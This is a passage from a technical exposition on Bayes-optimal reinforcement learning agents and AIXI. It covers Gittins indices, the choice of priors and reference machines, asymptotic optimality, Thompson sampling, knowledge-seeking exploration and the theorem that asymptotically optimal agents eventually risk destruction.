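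In experiments, this planner's advantage varied widely. In a common benchmark maze, it collected an average total reward of 965, against 818 for the best competing method and 185 for one that used an exploration bonus. On a simpler task with two loops, it scored 387.6 and the bonus method 386.0. The competing methods were approximations too, so the results reflect the quality of the search as well as the benefit of planning to learn.

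### The Gittins index

Bandit problems can be solved exactly by a simpler method. It gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index, which depends on that option alone, and the agent always takes the option with the highest index. Peter Whittle also tells of a well-known researcher who, on hearing that the problem had been solved, replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved". *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) credits the first solution, which used this method, to John Gittins and David Jones in 1974.

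Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as a comparison with a sure thing: it is the guaranteed alternative that would make the agent indifferent between taking it and trying the uncertain option. In the safe-or-untried example with discounting, call the guaranteed reward per step λ. Trying first is worth 0.3 + 0.7γλ, because after a failure the agent falls back on λ from the next step. Setting this equal to λ gives

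λ = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7γ)

At γ = 0 the index is 0.3, the plain average. It rises to 0.46 at γ = 0.5, slightly below the safe action's 0.5, and to 0.81 at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.9 should therefore give up a guaranteed reward of 0.8 per step to try an action that will probably yield nothing, because it can return to the guaranteed reward after one bad result.

Scully and Terenin also show that looking one step ahead isn't enough to find the best action. In their example, an agent can pay to open boxes and keeps one prize at the end. One box is already open and holds 10. Box 1 costs 1 to open and holds 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise nothing. Box 2 also costs 1 and holds 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, for an expected 11 against 10.6. But it can open the other box if the first is empty, which makes starting with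 box 1 worth 11.3 and starting with box 2 worth 11.4. Each box has an index, which is the prize in hand at which opening the box would break even on average. The index is 12 for box 1, since half of (14 − 12) equals the cost of 1, and 13 for box 2. Opening the box with the higher index first gives the best order, so the agent doesn't need to search through possible sequences. Looking only one step ahead loses little here, but in other cases of the same problem the loss can be arbitrarily large.

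The theorem behind the index applies only when the options are independent and taking one leaves the others unchanged. In most environments an action changes the situation for later actions, so the options cannot be scored separately in this way. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call optimal learning in general Markov decision processes intractable and use bandits only as a local approximation. Even for bandits, the proofs require geometric discounting and an infinite future, according to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). With a fixed last step, an index strategy can explore too readily. In one counterexample it switches to the second option at a threshold of 0.082, when the Bayes-optimal threshold is 0.116. However, the index and Bayes-optimal strategies behaved almost identically in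 simulations with two options and short horizons.

### What the agent can count on

A Bayes-optimal agent is optimal relative to the weights it gives the candidate environments. In the safe-or-untried example, an agent that knew the true candidate from the start would average 0.3m + 0.7 × 0.5m = 0.65m. Once m is at least 3, the Bayes-optimal agent expects 0.35 less than this, however long it runs, because it makes one trial that will probably fail. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the best value under the mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values under the separate candidates, so the Bayes-optimal agent can never expect more than an agent that knew the true candidate.

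He also proves that no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. Another policy can beat the Bayes-optimal agent in some environments, but its weighted gains there never exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. With three steps left, staying with the safe action yields 0.5 more reward than trying the untried action if the untried action gives no reward, and 1.5 less if it gives a reward of 1. The weighted gain from staying safe is 0.35 and the weighted loss is 0.45. This comparison gives a designer who disagrees with the weights no reason to prefer the Bayes-optimal agent.

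There is also a guarantee about the true environment μ, provided that μ is among the candidates. For any policy π, the value that the agent predicts for π approaches the true value as long as the agent keeps following π:

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0, with probability 1

Leike proves this for every countable list of candidates. It holds because ξ contains μ with weight w(μ), so the probability that ξ assigns to any course of events is at least w(μ) times the true probability. If the agent kept making prediction errors of a fixed size, the ratio of ξ's probability for the actual history to μ's would shrink towards zero and eventually fall below w(μ). The expected squared errors over an infinite run sum to at most ln(1/w(μ)), which is about 1.2 for a candidate with a starting weight of 0.3. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) derives the convergence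 of predictions from a classical theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

This result covers only the policy that the agent follows. *Exploration Potential* (2016) stresses that the agent's model of the environment need not converge to the truth, and that the agent may never learn to predict the value of the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.5 in the safe-or-untried example and the untried action in fact pays 1. Trying it has a value of 0.475 under the mixture, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent plays safe. It correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 at every step, but its weight on the true candidate stays at 0.3 forever, and it earns half of what it could.

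The guarantee also does not depend on planning well. Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that predicts with a single candidate, chosen by a trade-off between simplicity and fit. In the example, the agent that uses only the most probable candidate also predicts its own rewards perfectly, while believing that the untried action gives no reward. So accurate predictions are weak evidence that an agent has found the best action. Whether it ever tests its mistaken beliefs depends on its horizon and on the weights it started with.

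## Choosing the candidate environments and their weights

The designer has to choose a Bayes-optimal agent's candidate environments and their weights, and these choices limit how well the agent can perform. A short list lets the agent learn quickly but may leave out the true environment. Adding candidates makes the list more likely to include it, but the weights have to add up to one, so each new candidate takes weight from the others.

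A long list of candidates does little harm to prediction. With equal weights, the bound given earlier on the total squared prediction error, ln(1/w(μ)), is the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. It is 0.7 for two candidates, 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) recommend the smallest class that contains the truth, but they regard superfluous candidates as a short-term problem, because evidence eventually outweighs any starting weight above zero.

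A long list of candidate environments can lead to far more mistakes when an agent has to act than when it only has to predict. Hutter considers environments in which exactly one of many actions gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Suppose there are 1,024 actions and one candidate for each. Each failure rules out only one candidate, so in the worst case the agent fails 1,023 times. Now suppose a predictor has to continue a string of zeros and ones, with 1,024 equally weighted candidate strings. If it always predicts the next digit found in the majority of the remaining candidates, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes.

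### When the true environment is missing

The convergence proofs assume that the true environment μ is one of the candidates, which statisticians call the realizable case. If it isn't, the agent can grow more confident with experience without becoming more accurate.

Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, but the agent's only candidates for that probability are 0.8 and 0.2, with equal weights. Each reward multiplies the ratio of the two weights by four in favour of 0.8, and each pull without a reward divides it by four. After a hundred pulls, the agent has typically seen about sixty rewards, which puts the ratio at 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. The agent is now practically certain of 0.8, although the true probability is 0.6. If a second lever always gives a reward of 0.7, the agent will still wrongly prefer the first, and further pulls will usually make it more certain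 of 0.8.

If the lever instead pays with probability 0.5, an agent that keeps pulling it never settles on either candidate. Five more rewards than blanks give the 0.8 candidate a weight of 99.9%, and five more blanks than rewards give the 0.2 candidate the same weight. Because rewards and blanks are equally likely, both surpluses keep recurring, and the agent repeatedly switches from being almost certain of one candidate to being almost certain of the other.

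### Every computable environment

AIXI's candidate class includes every environment that a computer program can simulate. Leike considers it a rather weak assumption that a class this large contains the true environment. The assumption still requires the real world to be computable. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a widely accepted conjecture, but the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

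The class also excludes any world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. According to Genewein and colleagues, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues removes this limitation by using a class of environments that can contain other universal agents.

An infinite list cannot have equal weights, so AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments. To measure simplicity, the designer first fixes a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment ν, written K(ν), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on this machine. The weight is then

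w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

and each additional bit halves it. These weights are known as the universal prior. There is a simple way to see where the powers of two come from: if someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for every bit, the chance of producing one particular program of length ℓ would be 2^(−ℓ). Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior does justice to two old pieces of advice. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham recommended the simplest.

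Suppose a 10-bit program describes an environment that returns zeros and ones at random, and a 20-bit program describes one that returns a fixed pattern. The random environment starts with 1,024 times as much weight as the patterned one. Each time the pattern continues, this ratio halves, because the random environment gave that percept a probability of 1/2. After ten percepts the two have equal weight, and after twenty the patterned environment has 1,024 times as much.

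AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this prior. In Hutter's formula each program q has its own weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length, and the agent takes the action aₜ with the highest value of

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over all programs q that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when they receive the actions a₁…aₘ. The rest is the expectimax formula from before. Bayes' rule doesn't appear separately because the programs must also reproduce everything that has already happened, so a program that gets one past percept wrong drops out of the sum. (Some programs stop producing percepts at some point, so the probabilities in this mixture can add up to less than one.)

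### In what sense AIXI is optimal

In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He expected it to be universally optimal but had not yet proved it. Part of the support was that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth and that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also suggested regarding AIXI as optimal by construction, just as people who accept the prior in a Bayesian bandit problem accept the Gittins index as the solution.

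The same paper gives an example showing that no agent can approach the best possible reward in every computable environment. The agent starts by choosing between two actions, A and B. In one environment, A leads to a reward of 1 forever and B to 0 forever, and in another the rewards are reversed. Whichever action the agent chooses, it gets 0 forever in one of the two environments.

Narrower classes of environments allow stronger guarantees. Hutter showed that if a single policy eventually earns as much reward per step in every environment in a class as an agent that knows the environment, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does too. Such a policy exists for bandits and for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

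Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's objective into a measure of intelligence. Informally, it is an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments ν, of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the first step. This weighted sum is also the value of π under the mixture ξ, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No agent can score exactly 1, because one computable environment always gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Equally, none can score 0, because another always gives 1.

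### A third candidate

In the safe-or-untried example, the good candidate had a weight of 0.3 and the worthless one 0.7, and the agent tried the untried action if it had at least three steps left. We can split the 0.7 equally between the worthless candidate and a new, ruinous one, in which taking the untried action even once makes the reward 0 on that step and every later step, whatever the agent does.

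| Candidate | Weight | Reward from the first trial | Best reward per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Worthless | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ruinous | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

After a trial the agent can expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.475 per step, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by staying safe. Over m steps, the expected total reward is 0.3 + 0.475(m − 1) for trying first and 0.5m for staying safe. With three steps left the totals are 1.25 and 1.5, and with a thousand they are about 475 and 500. The agent therefore never tries, at any horizon and with any discount factor. A longer horizon made the trial worthwhile in the two-candidate version, but here it only increases the expected loss from trying.

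Waiting doesn't help either, because safe steps still provide no evidence and the weights stay at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35.

The agent's caution is correct given its weights, and if those weights are reasonable, the danger is real. But small changes in the weights can change the decision. A success gains 0.5 per later step and ruin loses 0.5, so a trial can be worthwhile only if the good candidate has more weight than the ruinous one. With 0.25 on the ruinous candidate and 0.45 on the worthless one, the agent tries whenever it has ten or more steps left. If a tenth of the total weight moves from the worthless candidate to the ruinous one, the agent never tries.

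### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. But any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes the complexity by at most the interpreter's length (the invariance theorem). A 10-bit interpreter can change a candidate's weight by a factor of up to 1,024, but it adds only 10 × ln 2, or about 7, to a predictor's error bound. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the usual reply to worries about the choice of machine, that predictors with different universal priors converge as they see more data.

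That reply fails for agents, because an agent's actions determine which data it sees. In the three-candidate example, a factor much smaller than 1,024 is enough to stop the agent from trying, and it then collects no evidence that could undo the effect. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem, by constructing reference machines on which AIXI behaves very badly.

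Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. For their **indifference prior**, Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program; if the bit is 0, it passes the action on unchanged. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so on every step the rest of the program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever the agent chose. The agent can't learn to compensate, because each bit affects only one step and gives no information about the next. Every policy therefore has the same expected return and is Bayes-optimal, so what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

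This construction is easy to object to, and Leike and Hutter themselves call such a machine unnatural. The machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the designer has to know m to build it. If the agent lives longer than planned, its later actions matter again.

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. It starts from any computable policy π, such as one that always does nothing. Leike's thesis gives a version of the proof that pairs every candidate environment with a modified copy. The copy behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from π. The new prior puts a share 1 − ε of the weight on the copies and leaves the remaining share ε distributed as before, where ε can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal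 prior.

As long as the agent follows π, each twin predicts the same percepts as its original, and the shares stay at 1 − ε and ε. If the agent departs from π, the twins pay nothing, and the rest of the mixture can contribute at most ε, because values never exceed 1. So

value of departing from π ≤ (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε

With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01 per step. It deviates only when it expects almost no reward from π, because it then has little to lose.

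An agent with such a prior can keep playing the first slot machine it tries forever, as long as the machine pays something. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a binary string, it can follow a policy that gets only every third symbol right, although guessing by coin toss would get half right. Its predictions of its own rewards still become accurate, as they do for any Bayes-optimal agent whose candidate environments include the true one.

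To rule out such machines, a designer could require that the chosen machine and some ordinary one can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. This helps with the indifference prior, because the interpreter in one direction needs m bits. It may not exclude the dogmatic prior if π is simple. With ε = 0.01, 7 bits are enough in that direction, and the interpreter in the other direction needs only roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε. Leike and Hutter also observe that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. They discuss Markus Müller's (2010) attempt to find natural machines from how easily universal machines simulate one another on average, but the average he was looking for does not exist.

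There are exceptions. An agent that maximises only the next reward does well at sequence prediction with any universal prior, because later punishments don't affect its choices. In ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayes-optimal agent whose effective horizon grows without limit eventually acts optimally. These environments contain no inescapable punishment, so the designer cannot include the twins among them.

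### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

AIXI remains Pareto optimal under the bad priors, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If policy B did at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere, the two would choose different actions after some history. But the class contains an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B there, so B cannot do at least as well as A everywhere. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

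In a small class the property does exclude some policies. If the good and worthless candidates are the only ones, it excludes a policy that tries the untried action, gets a reward of 1 and then returns to the safe action. Repeating the new action would be better under the good candidate and no worse under the worthless one. When the class contains every computable environment, any behaviour is sensible in at least one of them. For example, there is an environment in which returning to the safe action brings a reward of 1 forever and repeating the new action brings ruin.

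Intelligence scores still distinguish between policies, but the ranking depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Such a policy can follow a finite table of the worst actions for the first k steps, and if k is large, discounting makes later rewards count for little. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow that policy. The resulting agent is optimal for its own reference machine but scores close to the minimum on the original one.

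One can also keep the agent fixed and change the weights used to score it. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's usual first action brings a reward of 0 forever and any other first action brings 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine.

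### AIXI as an upper bound

Eleven years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, present AIXI as the upper bound of machine intelligence. They mean that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although other agents can earn more in some environments. This is true for every reference machine because it follows from the definition of the score. Even when a dogmatic reference machine makes AIXI do nothing, AIXI still gets the top score measured with that machine.

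The two results are compatible because the upper bound compares agents on a fixed machine, while Leike and Hutter's results show how much can change with a different machine. In the three-candidate example, staying safe is the best policy for an agent with weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, and it earns 0.5 per step. Under the original weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the same policy still earns 0.5, but a better policy would earn almost 0.65 in the long run. A designer can't use either comparison to work out what the agent will earn in the environment it faces.

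This makes the upper bound less reassuring than it sounds. Meulemans and colleagues still call AIXI a theoretical gold standard, but they grant that a badly chosen prior can keep it from ever acting optimally. Leike prefers to treat AIXI as an abstract description of a strong AI and advises against using it as instructions for building one.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This could work very well for the agent in the example, but only if the data included a record of somebody else taking the untried action and getting a reward of 1. A single such record would rule out both of the other candidates.

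## Exploring enough without ruin

Without a record of what an action does, the agent can find out only by trying it. A Bayes-optimal agent will do this only while the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, so it can permanently stop exploring while its beliefs are still wrong.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either never gives a reward, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At step 0, action 1 has a 1/4 chance of giving a reward of 1, so the value of trying it once is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

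Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the weight of "never" to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. Action 0 provides no evidence, so the figure stays the same and the agent never tries action 1 again. If the payments actually start at step 500, it earns half of what it could from then on. Given its weights, the agent is right to stop, because it sees only a 1% chance that action 1 will ever pay.

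### Asymptotic optimality

A designer who doesn't trust the prior may want a guarantee that holds whatever the prior is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two such guarantees. Both concern the gap between the best value that any policy could achieve from the present history onwards and the value of the agent's own policy:

gap = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent makes only eleven mistakes in the first 1,024 steps, and the average gap goes to zero. But the gap is at least 1 − γ at every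 mistake, so the policy is only weakly asymptotically optimal.

In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike states that for every Bayes-optimal policy whose candidates include all computable environments, there is an environment in which the gap is always 1/2 from some step on. This theorem holds for every prior, whereas the dogmatic prior of the previous section required a peculiar reference machine.

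The proof starts with an environment μ in which a safe action pays 0.5 and an exploratory action leads into a stretch without reward. This stretch lasts longer the later the agent enters it, so entering at step t is worth at most 1/t. A Bayes-optimal agent learns to predict its own rewards, so if it kept entering the stretch forever, the value it expected on entering would fall towards zero. But μ is deterministic and true, so its weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ), and the agent can always expect at least w(μ)/2 from playing safe. It must therefore stop exploring at some step. A second environment matches μ up to that step, after which the exploratory action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent stops exploring at the same step there, so it never discovers this reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

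Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard either, for the class of all deterministic computable environments and any computable discounting. Suppose "up" gives reward 0.5, "down" gives 0 and γ is 0.9. Three downs in a row reduce value by at least 0.13, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making such runs. Let T be a step after its last one. A second environment is the same until T, but afterwards the third down in a row gives reward 1, and so does every later down. Going down repeatedly now has value 0.9² = 0.81. The policy never makes the run, so it receives the same percepts as before and gets a value of at most 0.5. Other discount factors change the length of the run, but the gap is always at least 1/4. In Kim and Lee's restatement, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is strongly optimal to within any error below 1/4.

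This construction depends on knowing when the policy makes its last run, and an agent can prevent that by exploring at random times. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that an agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t explores ever more rarely but never stops, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. This schedule isn't enough in every environment. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of times the agent explores at one of them is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it will probably try the opportunity at most twice.

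### Bursts of exploration

Lattimore and Hutter add exploration to an agent that otherwise trusts a single model. The agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and does the following:

1. It takes the first environment on the list that fits the whole history as its model.
2. At step n it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts log n steps, and a coin toss decides each action.
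3. Outside the bursts it follows the best policy for its model.

With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. If its model leads to a policy much worse than the optimal one, some sequence of actions within the effective horizon would expose the error. The agent explores in infinitely many bursts, which eventually become longer than the horizon, so one of them will include those actions by chance.

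The wait can be extremely long. With γ = 0.9 and natural logarithms, bursts reach the effective horizon of 44 steps only after about 10¹⁹ steps. Even then, 44 random choices between two actions produce a given sequence about once in 18 trillion attempts. The theorem shows that an agent can meet the weak standard in principle, but gives no practical way to explore.

Each burst of exploration has to last a whole effective horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each burst takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, and the average gap can't go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal for one discount function of this kind, with weights 1/(k(k + 1)).

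### Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule for dividing patients between treatments extends to general environments. The agent draws one candidate environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, then updates the weights and draws again.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the optimal value goes to zero for any countable class that contains the true environment. This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean. The environments may be random and contain traps, and the discount weights need only have a finite sum.

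The reason is easiest to see when the environments are deterministic. If the agent draws a candidate that is too optimistic, it follows that candidate's policy, gets less reward than predicted and rules the candidate out. If the candidate is too pessimistic, following its policy may not rule it out, because the agent never does anything that would contradict it. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent will also draw it, or one much like it, and get more reward than the pessimistic candidate allows, which rules that candidate out.

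Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. It commits to each environment it samples for a whole horizon, so it sometimes continues with a policy that its observations already show to be a mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes it as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues had left open whether it was.

In the three-candidate example, where the Bayes-optimal agent never takes the untried action, Thompson sampling takes it as soon as it draws the good candidate. Safe steps leave the weights unchanged, so the probability of drawing that candidate stays at 0.3 in each period until then. The probability of taking the action within ten periods is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

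| True environment | Always safe, reward per step | Thompson sampling, reward per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worthless | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruinous | 0.5 | 0 |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in all three rows. This holds even in the last row, because no policy could earn more than 0 once the agent has ruined itself. The cautious agent is not asymptotically optimal in the first row. But if the weights are right, it earns more on average, 0.5 per step compared with 0.475 for Thompson sampling.

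Thompson sampling can also be wasteful where nothing is dangerous. Leike and colleagues describe a set of bandits in which the first arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose the first arm gives 0.99 and there are 1,000 others. The Bayes-optimal agent, if it discounts heavily enough, stays with the first arm and gets 0.01 less per step than the best arm would give. An agent that draws a new candidate at every step never chooses the first arm. It tries about 500 others before it finds the best one, and then needs about 50,000 steps to make up the reward it lost.

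### Optimism

An optimistic agent keeps a set of candidate environments that fit the history. It picks the one with the highest achievable value, follows the best policy for it, and discards it if the percepts contradict it. The agent either gets the high reward it predicted or learns that the candidate was wrong.

In the three-candidate example, this agent tries the untried action on the first step, since the good candidate has the highest value. It would do the same if the good candidate had a weight of one in a million, because an optimistic agent ignores the candidates' weights. Leike credits Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter with showing that optimistic agents can achieve asymptotic optimality, but according to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the guarantee is the weak one and covers only a restricted set of environments. The method doesn't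 extend directly to all computable environments because, for any history and any action, some computable environment fits the history and gives a reward of 1 forever after that action. An optimistic agent would therefore value every action equally.

### Seeking information for its own sake

A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and chooses the actions that it expects to change its beliefs most. If the weights are w(ν | h) before a stretch of experience h′ and w(ν | hh′) after it, the information gained is

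IG = the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν | hh′) · log[w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h)]

In the three-candidate example, the safe action has an expected information gain of zero until the agent tries the other one. Trying the other action once has an expected gain of 0.88 bits, because it shows whether the good candidate is true. If the reward is 0, one safe step afterwards shows whether the action was worthless or ruinous, which brings the expected total to 1.58 bits. A purely knowledge-seeking agent therefore tries the action immediately.

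The agent seeks changes in its beliefs rather than surprising percepts. Leike notes that an agent that seeks surprising percepts gets distracted by noise. For example, a machine that displays random digits is always surprising, but once the agent knows that the digits are random, it learns nothing from watching them.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, combines exploration with collecting reward. The agent calculates how much information it could gain within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, it explores for a whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class that contains the true environment, as long as the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age.

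Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, that meets the strong standard. It considers expeditions of every length m, each of them the most informative plan for m steps. At every step it may take the action that one of these expeditions calls for, with probability

the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain)

where η is a constant. Otherwise it acts Bayes-optimally. Inq can drop an expedition at any step, so it doesn't keep committing itself to long and costly detours. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, and the chance of exploring goes to zero as the agent uses it up. By then its predictions are accurate for every course of action within its horizon, including those it doesn't take. Cohen and colleagues prove strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, random ones included, provided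 that the horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. Kim and Lee's model-free agent AIQI gets within a chosen error of the same standard, under an added assumption about its predictors, by exploring at a small constant rate.

In the three-candidate example with η = 1, one-step expeditions alone make Inq try the untried action with probability 1/2 at every step. If either the good or the ruinous candidate is the true environment, Inq will almost certainly have found the good environment or ruined itself within ten steps.

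Cohen and colleagues also tested a simplified Inq in grid-worlds where one cell gave a reward with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On a 20 × 20 grid it beat Thompson sampling, which often sampled candidate environments where the rewarding cell was beyond its six-step planning horizon and then moved at random. Good exploration in such a grid just means visiting new cells, so the experiment doesn't test how the agents cope with danger.

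### Curiosity killed the cat

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter later proved that the danger comes from asymptotic optimality itself. Their theorem concerns a policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It assumes that the true environment is computable and contains no "heaven", meaning that with probability 1 the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1. Under these assumptions, for every event E, the probability is 1 that E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

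An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan of k steps would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise it is inaccessible. For a weakly optimal policy, the slightly weaker conclusion is that either the event happens or such situations stop making up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often, provided it keeps having the opportunity. Suppose it tried some plan only five times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's history fits both environments. In the second, the best policy has a value of 1 once the agent is a single step from completing the sixth attempt, while the agent's own value stays below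 1 because it never gets the permanent reward. The gap therefore doesn't go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. The same argument works for any computable plan and any finite number of attempts. If a plan causes E with probability 0.01 each time, the chance that E has happened is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500, and it approaches 100% as the attempts continue.

Now let E be the agent's destruction. A robot that lives near a cliff will eventually go over it, unless it first becomes unable to, even if it tries. The paper calls this loss of ability incapacitation and compares it to a psychiatric hospital taking away a patient's pens. It deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers any definition.

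The no-heaven assumption is mild. It allows the maximum reward infinitely often and excludes only environments where the agent repeatedly gets near-maximal reward over most of its horizon, without end. Dropping the assumption wouldn't make the known agents safe, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything with or without it. The assumption about the class is more restrictive, since the proof needs the class to include the strange environment that rewards the sixth attempt. The theorem doesn't apply if a designer can rule out such environments in advance, but the designer must know enough about the world to justify doing so.

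"Incapacitated" may be too strong. An agent with copies of itself in many secure places might have lost nothing useful by becoming unable to destroy itself, and the paper concedes that an event can become inaccessible without the agent being truly incapacitated. The theorem also gives no time limit, because asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain behaviour over any finite period. An agent could be careful for a million years and still be asymptotically optimal.

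But that freedom also counts against asymptotic optimality as a design goal. It guarantees nothing about the period a designer cares about, and in the long run it requires the agent to test every hazard it can still reach. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on is asymptotically optimal. Leike considers asymptotic optimality the only objective and nontrivial standard available for general environments, but he also concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. Orseau's result therefore no longer looks like a plain defect of AIXI, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, accepting a small chance of missing out forever. But such caution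 is only as good as the agent's prior, and a dogmatic prior makes an agent just as cautious about harmless actions.

### Regret when every mistake can be undone

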